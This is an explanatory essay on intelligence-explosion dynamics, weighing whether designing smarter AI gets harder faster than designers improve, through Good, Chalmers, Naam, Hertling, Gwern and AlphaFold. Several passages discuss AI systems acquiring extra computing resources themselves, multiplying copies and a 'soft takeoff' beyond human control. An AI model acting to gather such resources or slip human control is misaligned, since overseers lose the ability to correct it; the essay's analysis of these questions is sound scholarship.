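# Does Designing Smarter Minds Get Harder Faster Than Designers Get Smarter?

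## What it means for smarter minds to be harder to design

An intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, those design better ones still, and the newest soon far exceed human intelligence. Parts of this loop already exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) notes that AI systems have found better ways to train neural networks, found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Nobody has settled whether the loop would speed up, hold a steady pace or slow to a stop once it no longer depended on people. That depends on how much better each new system is at design and how much harder the next one is to design.

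### Good's inference and its missing premise

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

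In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reasons that a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first such machine, so the second can be more intelligent than the first. By the same reasoning, the third can be more intelligent than the second, and so on.

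In this chain, each machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, but the gain could be any size. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain over the starting point never reaches 22 per cent. Ruling out such cases requires assuming what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

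Suppose a team takes one year to design machine A, and A does design work twice as fast as the team. If A's successor takes twice as much work to design as A did, A will need a year, and the pace will not change. If the successor takes three times as much work, A will need eighteen months. If it takes one and a half times as much, A will need nine months. A is a better designer than its makers in all three cases, so Good's reasoning applies equally well to each, including the one in which progress slows down.

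Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes, without saying so, that each new machine is better at design by at least as much as the next machine is harder to design. This has to hold at every round because, as Ord notes, the argument assumes that each machine can repeat what the last one did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and responds that it may not if ideas become harder to find or the process runs short of an essential input.

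Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, to show that a process can feed back on itself without being self-sustaining. Whether the reaction in that pile of uranium and graphite would sustain itself depended on k, roughly the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn out of the pile in steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. One more pull brought k to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down. Fissions had also caused further fissions before that last pull, but not enough of them to sustain the reaction. Yudkowsky presents the pile as a simple case to start from, not as evidence about AI.

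### Three meanings of "harder"

People who agree that smarter minds are "harder" to design may still disagree about what happens next, because the word can mean at least three things. It can refer to the total work needed to reach a level of intelligence, the extra work for the next fixed step (one more point on some scale), or the extra work for the next proportional gain (such as a doubling). If every point on a scale took 100 researcher-years, for example, the total work would rise with each point and each doubling would take twice as much work as the last, but each new point would take the same work as the one before.

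| Level reached | Total work | Work for the latest single point | Work for the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 400 |

Whether design appears to get harder depends on how progress is measured. In the same table, each additional point takes the same effort, but each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last. Total effort rises whenever progress takes any effort at all, so the useful measure is how fast it rises.

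In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is undersupported, draws a matching distinction for growth. A rise from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same relative growth as a rise from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as a rise from 2 to 3. His examples of ideas getting harder to find include both kinds. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Each drug is an absolute gain, whereas his computer chip example uses the research effort needed to keep doubling capacity, which is a relative gain. Rising effort per doubling is the weaker finding, because it can occur even when every point takes the same effort, as in the table above.

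Doublings are still the right unit for Good's question, because the designer's advantage is also proportional. In the table, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much work as the one before. If the designer's output also doubles each time, intelligence will double at regular intervals for as long as the pattern lasts.

If machine A can build on everything its makers learned, it has to do only the work in the last column, whereas if it must start from scratch, it has to do the total amount of work. The amounts differ greatly, but both columns in the table double from row to row, so the work grows equally fast either way. One number can therefore describe how difficulty rises under either assumption.

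### Exponents and elasticities

That number is an exponent, which a square can illustrate. Doubling the side of a square doubles its perimeter and quadruples its area, while doubling the area makes the side only about 1.4 times as long. These three relations have exponents of 1, 2 and one half, because 2 to the power 1 is 2, 2 to the power 2 is 4, and 2 to the power one half is about 1.4. The exponents are the same whatever the size of the original square. A relation in which every doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor is called a power law.

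Economists usually consider a one per cent change instead of a doubling. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If the side of a square grows by 1 per cent, its area grows by about 2 per cent, so the elasticity is 2, the same as the exponent in the formula for area. The elasticity of a power law always equals its exponent. In other relations the elasticity varies along the curve, so a value measured at one point may not hold further along.

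Two exponents are enough to restate Good's problem.

The design exponent, a, describes how fast a designer's output rises with its intelligence. A designer twice as intelligent does 2^a times as much design work in the same time, which is twice as much if a is 1, four times as much if a is 2, and about 1.4 times as much if a is 0.5.

The difficulty exponent, p, describes how fast the total work rises with the target level. Reaching a level twice as high takes 2 to the power p times the total work. In the table, p is 1. If p were 2, reaching levels 1 to 4 would take 100, 400, 900 and 1,600 researcher-years in total, so the second, third and fourth points would take 300, 500 and 700. If p were one half, the totals would be 100, 141, 173 and 200, and those points would take 41, 32 and 27. Each point would then take less work than the last, but each doubling would still take more, at 41, then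 59, then 83 researcher-years.

Doublings get harder whenever p is above zero, and single points get harder whenever p is above 1. Neither fact settles whether Good's intelligence explosion follows, because that depends on how p compares with a. If a is 2 and p is 1.5, minds get harder to design in all three senses of the word, but progress speeds up because designers improve faster still. If a is 0.5 and p is 0.8, each additional point of intelligence takes less work than the last, but progress still slows down.

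Both exponents make sense only if there is a scale on which one mind can be twice as intelligent as another. Chalmers assumes such a measure for simplicity. Ord is less comfortable with this, and points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, it would still be unclear what numbers to assign to the ranks.

### The three outcomes

The growth rate here is the percentage by which intelligence rises in a year. Suppose that people and computers outside the loop add nothing, and that the first doubling of intelligence takes one year.

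If a is greater than p, designers improve faster than their task gets harder, and the growth rate rises. When a exceeds p by 1, the second doubling takes six months and the third takes three. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising without any added human labour, computing power or other outside input.

If a equals p, the two effects cancel and the growth rate is constant. Growth is then exponential, with every doubling taking a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe this case as a knife-edge, because the slightest difference between the exponents makes growth speed up or slow down. A constant rate can still be fast or slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take 20.

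If a is less than p, the task gets harder faster than the designers improve, and the growth rate falls. When p exceeds a by 1, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. Cunningham and colleagues call this "fizzling out", but growth need not stop. With a at 1 and p at 2, machines that build on earlier work add the same number of points every year without end, and only the percentage growth shrinks. Chalmers describes a harsher case, a series that stays below a ceiling.

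The condition about outside inputs is easy to forget when looking at real industries. Chip capacity doubled about every two years for decades, which looks like the constant case, but the industry kept up that pace by adding far more labour and capital. Thorstad reports that the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014. Had the number of researchers stayed fixed, the doublings would have come more and more slowly. A steady or even accelerating trend in AI could likewise come from added money and machines, even if a stayed well below p the whole time.

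Opinions differ on whether designing smarter minds gets harder faster than designers get smarter. Yudkowsky thinks it does not, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The essayist Gwern agrees in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, arguing that approximate solutions and more computing power can get around problems that are intractable in theory. Cunningham and colleagues treat the question as empirical, and roughly estimate from existing data that the loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the difficulty does grow faster, because interesting real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and he expects designing minds to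 be one of these problems.

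## Ramez Naam's argument and its arithmetic

Naam first made this argument in February 2014, in two guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog. *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* argues mostly by analogy. *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* adds curves showing how intelligence would grow if each level were harder to reach than the last. The arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand, and the first version contained a mistake that Naam later corrected.

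### What Naam set out to refute

Naam argues against the "hard takeoff", an idea he takes from a 1993 essay by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge expected that a machine more intelligent than people would create a still more intelligent one in less time. In Naam's account of this idea, the steps keep getting shorter until each machine builds a better one in under a second, then in under a millisecond. He accepts that people could build a mind in a machine, since brains are only matter, but he thinks the hard takeoff idea is almost certainly wrong.

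Naam's main reason is that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. An exact simulation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which is impractical for more than a few electrons. Chemists therefore approximate, but the running time of even their fastest methods grows with the square of the system's size, so doubling the size quadruples the computation. Naam supposes that designing intelligence follows the same rule, which would make the difficulty exponent p equal to 2. He offers this as an analogy and has no measurement of how hard minds are to design.

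He also argues that corporations are already superhuman intelligences. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software for designing the next ones. This loop has helped double chip performance at a roughly constant pace, with no takeoff. A commenter on the blog SelfAwarePatterns objected that, by Naam's own analogy, Intel's collective intelligence was growing exponentially. This is a good objection, because a closed loop with a square law should slow down, and Intel's did not. But chipmakers kept adding people and money, so Intel's record fits a square law with growing inputs about as well as it fits a loop in balance. The example still shows that an organisation can improve its own tools for decades without a takeoff.

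Naam's remaining premise, which does not depend on an exponent, is that the first AI to surpass a human being would not surpass the combined ability of everyone who helped to make it, including the people behind its chips and the metallurgy those chips required. He puts their number in the tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands. If the AI could do a tenth as much design work as all its makers together, adding it to the group would raise the total work by 10 per cent. Under a square law, the level they could reach would rise by only about 5 per cent. But this reasoning compares the makers with a single AI, and ten copies would match them.

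### Baumbart's curves

In his second post, which Gwern quotes at length, Naam writes that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. The difficulty might rise with the square or the cube of the intelligence level, or exponentially. Paul Baumbart, a reader of the blog, put several such assumptions into a spreadsheet and plotted the results. In his caption, he defines intelligence as "ability to do A.I. R&D" and assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create an entity of intelligence 2.

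Under that definition, an entity twice as intelligent can do twice as much AI research, so the design exponent a equals 1. Only p can vary, which is why Naam can treat linear difficulty (p = 1) as the dividing line.

The caption does not give the formula, so what follows is a reconstruction. Suppose that each entity has the same length of time, one generation, to design its successor from scratch. Under a square law, level 1 takes 1 unit of work and level 2 takes 4, so an entity of intelligence 1 must do 4 units in a generation. Its successor, with intelligence 2, does 8 units. That is enough to reach the square root of 8, or 2.83. The next entity does 11.3 units and reaches 3.36. For any power law, the rule is:

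next level = 2 × (current level)^(1/p)

If the difficulty is exponential, so that designing a mind of level x takes e^x units of work (e is about 2.72), the next level is 2 plus the natural logarithm of the current level.

| Difficulty of level x | Start | 1st successor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (p = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| x^1.1 (p = 1.1) | 1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
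| x² (p = 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| x³ (p = 3) | 1 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| e^x | 1 | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.15 |

The square-law row agrees with the updated version of the first post on Naam's site. He writes there that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, that this second AI could manage only a further 19 per cent, and that the series would level off at an overall doubling. In the row, intelligence rises from 2 to 2.83 to 3.36, which are gains of 41 and 19 per cent, and the ceiling of 4 is twice 2. The table also agrees with Naam's remark that every non-linear curve on the chart converged.

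Naam describes the exponential curve as the lowest on the chart, but in the reconstruction it ends below the square curve and above the cube. Either the chart had no cube curve or Baumbart calculated the exponential or cube curve differently.

The square curve stops at 4 because an entity of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work in a generation, which is just enough to produce another entity of intelligence 4 from scratch.

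Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. But when intelligence converges, the ceiling can be low or very high. For a power law with exponent p, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p − 1)), which is 4 when p is 2, 8 when p is 1.5 and 2,048 when p is 1.1. In that last case, the tenth successor is about 108 times as intelligent as the starting point. Even with a ceiling of 4, if intelligence 1 stands for a whole team, as it does in Naam's example, a machine at the ceiling does as much AI research as four such teams.

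Gwern objects that Good and Vinge never required intelligence to grow without limit, only to end up somewhere above human level. In the debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam and the futurist George Dvorsky disagree on the same point. Dvorsky says nobody claims that AI will go from zero to infinity, only that it will go from zero to something very high fairly quickly. Naam replies that people should then stop using the word "singularity", which to him means dividing by zero. He adds that for many problems exponentially more computing power yields only something like linear progress.

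Naam is right about the word, but that does not answer Dvorsky's concern, which is how high intelligence would get and how soon. The curves show how high it would get for each assumed difficulty, but not how soon, because a generation could last a week or ten years. Ord calls this generation time a neglected parameter with a pivotal role.

On one point, the arithmetic supports Naam more than his own summary does. In Vinge's scenario, each step takes less time than the last. With p at 1, intelligence doubles once per generation, the same steady pattern that Naam found unalarming at Intel. Growth speeds up in this model only if p is below 1. At one half, for example, the levels run 1, 2, 8, 128. A hard takeoff therefore requires an easier problem than the linear one Naam uses as his threshold.

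### The 70 per cent figure

Naam's original post was more pessimistic than the updated one. He wrote that, under a square law, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI "only 70% as intelligent as itself", which he said was not escape velocity.

Naam's figure of 0.71 is the square root of 2 divided by 2. A designer with twice the intelligence does twice the work in the same time, and if the work required grows with the square of the level, twice the work reaches a level 1.41 times as high. The team had just built an AI of level 2, so that AI should be able to build a successor of level 2.83 (1.41 times 2), which is 41 per cent more intelligent than itself. Naam's figure would follow if the team could reach only level 1, because the AI would then reach 1.41, or 71 per cent of its own level.

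The original claim also implied that a more intelligent designer would do worse than a less intelligent one, since the team built a machine of intelligence 2 and the AI could build only one of 1.41. No difficulty exponent has that effect when both have the same time and equipment. As the exponent p grows, the AI's advantage over the team shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so in the worst case the AI also builds a machine of intelligence 2. Gwern reaches the same minimum by arguing that the AI could copy itself with little computation, and so "design" an equally intelligent machine.

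The 70 per cent figure would be correct if the AI had only a quarter of its makers' time. It would then do 2 units of work, where the team did 4, and reach 1.41. Naam set no such limit, and the updated post drops the figure. Without the mistake, the loop no longer fails at its first step but yields smaller gains each time. The case against a takeoff then depends on whether the total of those gains has a ceiling.

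### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling comes from the square law combined with a limit on each designer's work. The machine at level 4 stalls because it can do 16 units of work and needs more than 16 to improve on itself. Any source of extra work would get it past 4, but the reconstruction rules them all out. Each designer has a fixed amount of time, starts from nothing, works alone and has the same equipment as the one before.

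The time limit is the most artificial of these. A machine at level 4 that worked for two generations would do 32 units of work and build a successor of level 5.66. If each designer instead worked until it could produce something twice as intelligent as itself, the first three doublings would take one, two and four generations, as they do whenever p exceeds a by 1. Intelligence would reach 8 after seven generations and 16 after fifteen, and could eventually reach any level.

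Starting from nothing is almost as odd, because engineers normally improve an existing design. If each machine added its work to its predecessors' work, the square-law levels would run 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41 and keep rising. The second and third gains would then be 58 and 40 per cent, whereas Naam's text gives 40 and 19, so Baumbart's curves almost certainly assume a fresh start each time.

The curves are also for one designer at a time, but software is easy to copy. Running a fixed number of copies in every generation raises the square-law ceiling but doesn't remove it. If the copies' work adds up without loss, two copies raise the ceiling from 4 to 8, and a hundred raise it to 400. If a hundred copies get in each other's way and do the work of only ten, the ceiling is 40.

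Copies need computers to run on, and Naam noted that his curves leave out the new hardware that would arrive anyway through Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. They do include any better hardware that the AI designs for itself. Gwern singles out the assumption of fixed computation as glaring. He argues that even if each doubling of intelligence takes steeply more computation, an AI that can obtain more computation need not converge on any limit.

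In his first post, Naam says that computers get about 100 times faster every ten years, or double in speed roughly every eighteen months. If a generation also lasts eighteen months, and a machine with twice the computing power does twice the design work, then under a square law the entity of intelligence 2 does 16 units of work instead of 8 and builds a 4. Its successor, with four times the original computing power, does 64 units and builds an 8. The levels now run 1, 2, 4, 8, as in the linear case.

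Outside help drives all of that growth. If the hardware stopped improving, the fixed-time curve would again bend towards a ceiling, though a much higher one. With a at 1 and p at 2, longer working times, inherited designs and a fixed number of copies do not produce self-sustaining acceleration either. Growth would keep pace without outside help only if the machines obtained the extra resources themselves, for example if a machine twice as intelligent could also get twice as many computers. Naam's conclusion that AI would not ascend in the blink of an eye therefore holds up better than his curves do, if his guess about the difficulty is right.

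### Hertling's reply

The science fiction writer William Hertling answered both posts in 2014 and disputed very little of the arithmetic. He did not expect a hard takeoff either, but his reason was that an AI would have to test its ideas for improving itself. He imagines a first AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to try. If each idea needs 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse, testing them all takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. Hertling says the AI could not test many ideas at once, because a single copy of it already uses all the computers.

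This limit does not depend on how hard intelligence is to design, so it would apply even if p were well below 1. But Hertling's own estimates imply that it weakens over time. He expects Moore's Law to cut the number of computers the AI needs from 10,000 to 100 in ten years and to one in twenty. After ten years, the original 10,000 machines could test a hundred ideas at once, and the same round would take five days.

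Hertling and Naam disagree about what happens after the first AI. Naam compares one AI with the tens of thousands of people who made it, but Hertling thinks there would soon be many AIs, as happened with chess programs. He guesses that there are at most a few thousand very strong human players, while millions of computers, perhaps hundreds of millions, can run software that beats all of them. He expects general AI to spread in the same way. Within twenty years, the computers that once ran one such mind could run thousands, or run one up to 10,000 times faster. He calls this a soft takeoff and thinks it would put the future beyond human control even if no machine ever designed a better machine.

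This is a strong reply to Naam's point about the makers, because numbers and speed can make up for a lack of individual brilliance. Chess is a poor illustration, though, because a million computers playing separate games do not add up to one much stronger player, and a successor is a single design. Hertling's testing example is better, since a thousand ideas divide easily among a thousand workers. Running one mind faster avoids the coordination problem, but the mind must still wait for its experiments to finish. Hertling's schedule also assumes, without argument, that Moore's Law will continue at full speed for twenty more years.

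Hertling is less careful when he claims Naam's support on brain uploading, the copying of a person's brain into a computer. He says Naam agrees that uploads "approximating human intelligence" will be feasible around 2040. Naam forecast only that a computer fast enough to simulate a brain would arrive between 2035 and 2040. He added that nobody knows how detailed the simulation would need to be, and he listed features of real brains that the simulations of the day left out.

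Naam also doubted that anyone would pay for a strong AI, since nobody wants a car that might refuse to drive. Hertling answered that billions of dollars were already going into the field, and that a useful assistant needs goals and some initiative anyway. Hertling has been closer to right, since AI systems now help write the code for their successors. But Naam's doubt was about whether the loop would ever start, so its failure is not evidence about the value of p.

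Hertling's last complaint is that arguing for a distant singularity makes society less likely to prepare for the risks. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct. The complaint also only partly applies to Naam, who says in his debate with Dvorsky that runaway algorithms are already a worry and that he expects the risks from technology to grow as it becomes more powerful.

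## Whether designing a mind resembles intractable computing problems

Naam's curves level off because he assumes a high difficulty exponent p, which he bases on comparing mind design with problems that are hard for computers. In a passage of his second post that Gwern quotes, Naam adds more examples to the one from chemistry, namely finding the shortest route through many cities, modelling quantum systems exactly, and some cases of protein folding. The work for each of these can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and he thinks raising intelligence may well be like them.

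Keith Adams makes a more recent version of the argument in *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is* (2026), an essay on the website of the investor Pebblebed. He argues that nobody has a technical definition of intelligence, whereas computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, does define hardness. He expects hard problems to limit AIs much as they limit people.

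### What a scaling law covers

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. Clever methods avoid checking them all, but the worst-case time for every known method that guarantees the shortest trip on any map grows exponentially with the number of cities. The problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Most experts doubt that a fast method exists, but nobody has proved that none does.

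A law such as N² or 2^N describes how a method's running time grows with the size of the input. It usually refers to the hardest input of each size and to a method that must return the exact answer. It doesn't describe how long a particular or typical input takes, how much easier it would be to find a nearly correct answer, or how valuable the answer is.

### Gwern's objections

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern fills in the steps between these laws and the conclusion that AI will not change much. In this argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult, and no one can solve large instances of them. So the best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals, for slightly larger rewards, and gains little from them even over a long time. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference, and so would all AIs together.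 Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each premise questionable or false.

This reconstruction is broader than Naam's own argument, which is only about the task of designing the next mind. Some of Gwern's objections are about how hard that task is, and others are about what an AI could do in the world with a modest lead.

Gwern's objection about approximate answers bears directly on p. He cites a tour of 1,904,711 towns and other places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length by 2007. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page, which records the best tours, lists a slightly shorter one that Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025. It is about 7.5 million kilometres long and at most 0.0471 per cent (some 3,540 kilometres) longer than the optimum. Nobody knows the optimum, so the percentage is measured against a lower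 bound on the length of any tour.

The same records also show how much work the last improvements take. A tour from June 2003 was already within 0.083 per cent of that limit, and twenty-two more years of work closed less than half of the remaining gap. From October 2011 to June 2020, the record fell by only 7.6 kilometres. If minds were like routes, designers could get near the best possible design quickly and would then have almost nothing left to gain. Nobody knows how far today's AI systems are from the best possible design, so the example does not support either side on how far improvement could go.

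Many real problems are also much easier than the worst case. People routinely solve NP-hard problems in logistics and computer security, and Gwern notes that they have found exact shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. Specialised methods can also be faster than general ones. A program that sorts any kind of item by comparing pairs takes time proportional to at least N log N, but one that sorts only whole numbers from a limited range can take time proportional to N. People can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots can track their position.

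All of these could replace a steep law with a gentler one. But Naam's square law already allows for approximation, because he took it from approximate methods in chemistry. Gwern's objection is therefore much stronger against Naam's suggestion that the difficulty might be exponential than against his square law.

The speed differences Gwern describes do not change p. Better code or specialised chips can make one agent much faster than another that faces the same scaling law. Under a square law, a thousandfold speed advantage lets the faster agent handle problems about 32 times as large. Under a 2^N law, it allows only ten more cities. The same arithmetic applies to Gwern's argument that an AI could obtain thousands or millions of times more computing power. A millionfold increase allows a problem 1,000 times as large under the square law and only twenty more cities under the exponential one.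 These objections are strong if the difficulty of designing minds follows a power law and weak if it is exponential.

Gwern also argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. From their chess ratings, he calculates that Komodo, probably the best program of 2016, would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were the chance of winning each game, with no draws, the program would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This is a good reply to the claim that a slightly superhuman AI would hardly matter, but it does not show that such an AI could design its successor any faster. That depends on how much a small advantage adds to design work.

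### Protein folding as a test

One of Naam's examples allows a real test because AI has since made great progress on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025) recounts Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids has at least 3^200 possible shapes. Trying each for a millionth of a billionth of a second would take about 10^80 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

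According to *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences*, protein folding is probably not an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest whose answers a computer can check quickly), because a real protein chain follows an energy landscape and visits only a tiny share of its possible shapes. In theory, the worst-case folding time still rises steeply with chain length. *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* gives an estimate by Finkelstein and Badretdinov of roughly e to the power n^(2/3) nanoseconds for a chain of n amino acids. With the constants set to 1 and a correction term left out, a chain of 100 takes about two seconds and a chain of 200 about eight days.

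For decades, predicting the shape from the sequence was also hard in practice. Methods that used only physics fell short of atomic accuracy, and according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun using statistical work-arounds by around 2010. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind. In 2020, it entered a contest to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

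AlphaFold 2 did this by learning from known structures and the sequences of related proteins, without solving the physics. Jumper and colleagues still describe molecular simulation as intractable even for moderately sized proteins. Balasco and colleagues divide the folding problem into the forces that make a shape stable, the path by which a chain reaches that shape, and the prediction of the shape. They think AlphaFold and similar programs are close to solving only the last of these. When they gave AlphaFold a small protein with up to eight mutations, each of which could completely destabilise it in experiments, the program still predicted the normal structure.

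Later versions have the same weakness. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, which also predicts where small molecules attach to a protein, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. They altered the attachment sites in 285 protein complexes so that the molecules should no longer fit. In more than half of the cases the program had originally predicted correctly, it still put the molecule in the same place.

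AlphaFold 2 therefore solved a narrower problem than the one Naam had in mind, but its solution was what many biologists needed. This supports Gwern's point about specialised and approximate methods.

AlphaFold's running time rises at least as steeply as that of Naam's N² methods. Jumper and colleagues report that one version of the network takes 0.6 minutes for a protein of 256 amino acids and 2.1 hours for one of 2,500. The time rises 210-fold for a roughly tenfold increase in length, which implies an exponent of about 2.3, though the longer protein exceeded the graphics chip's memory and this may have inflated its time. AlphaFold's advantage is that it produces a much better answer for a practical amount of computation.

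Running time is also only part of the difficulty. AlphaFold learned from the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, which had often taken laboratories months or years each to determine. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of newer programs of this kind depends strongly on how closely a case resembles their training data. Designers of minds more intelligent than any that exist have no comparable set of examples.

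The proteins in nature may also be unusually easy cases. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* summarises Yudkowsky's argument that AI's success was predictable. He reasons that evolution repeatedly found proteins that fold reliably, so the problem must have a benign structure that a learning program can exploit. Evolution also found minds, so the same may be true of designing them, at least up to the human level. Cryptography, Adams's model of a hard problem, is different because cryptographers deliberately choose hard problems.

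### An attempted proof

In a 2024 paper, Iris van Rooij and colleagues went beyond analogy and claimed to prove that no computer could feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that their proof concerns a different problem. The proof covers learning from any set of examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including deliberately scrambled ones, whereas human behaviour is one highly structured set. By the same reasoning, he argues, computers could not learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, even though they have learned to do so.

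A valid proof of impossibility would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to allow for learning programs whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the task. The impossibility claim therefore remains unproven. The claim that the task is feasible is also unproven, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved it.

### The sceptic's reply

Naam could accept nearly all of this and still be right about p. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, so his square law counts as tractable, as would N³ or even N^10. When the design exponent a is 1, as in his model, growth slows whenever p is above 1. Showing that mind design is not NP-hard would not show that p is below 1, or even below 3.

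Chess and Go illustrate this. Gwern uses them against the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who expects some mathematics to remain too hard for computers. Gwern points out that both games are hard in the same formal sense, yet computers now beat everyone at them. But those victories took enormously more computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributes half or more of the improvement in each field to computing power, including the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Each extra unit of computing power had only a tiny effect, but the amount in use had grown by between 38 and 145 per cent a year since 1990, which is between 25-fold and about 7,800-fold per decade. Steady progress can therefore require steeply rising inputs even when nobody needs an exact solution.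 These figures do not measure p, because they describe how well programs perform a task rather than the work of designing better programs.

The analogy itself also has a problem, which affects both sides. A scaling law needs a measure of problem size, N. For routes N is the number of cities, and for proteins it is the length of the chain, but nobody has agreed on what N would be for a mind. Gwern complains that he cannot tell what inputs and outputs Naam's scaling refers to. The size of the brain or network, the obvious candidate, does not translate directly into intelligence. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and Gwern finds it hard to argue that it is 284 times smarter.

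The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the work of designing a neural network grows with the square of its number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns). If doubling its intelligence takes four times as many parameters, each doubling multiplies the work by 16, and p is 4. If it takes only 1.4 times as many, each doubling doubles the work, and p is 1. Both cases follow the same N² law, but with a equal to 1, progress would slow sharply in the first case and stay steady in the second.

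## How two exponents decide between explosion, steady growth and slowdown

Comparing mind design with other hard problems doesn't give a value for p, but we can calculate what any given value would imply. Baumbart's curves show the implications for machines that each start from scratch. The outcome changes if each machine builds on its predecessors' work.

### The threshold when work accumulates

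Suppose reaching level 1 takes one unit of work and that a designer at level 1 does one unit a year. Reaching level I then takes I^p units in total, and a designer at level I does I^a units a year.

How fast intelligence rises depends on the work for the next point alone. Close to level I, each point takes about p × I^(p − 1) units. If p is 2, for example, level 10 takes 100 units in total and level 11 takes 121, so the step between them takes 21 units, where the formula gives 20. (The formula is exact only for very small steps.) Dividing the designer's yearly work by the work per point gives the speed in points a year, which mathematicians write as dI/dt:

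dI/dt = I^a / (p × I^(p − 1)) = I^(a − p + 1) / p

Dividing this speed by I gives the growth rate, I^(a − p)/p. This rate rises with I if a exceeds p, stays at 1/p if a equals p, and falls if a is less than p. Each doubling of I takes 2^(p − a) times as long as the one before.

If a equals p, intelligence grows exponentially, reaching e^(t/p) after t years. With both exponents at 1, it is 2.7 after one year, 7.4 after two and 20 after three.

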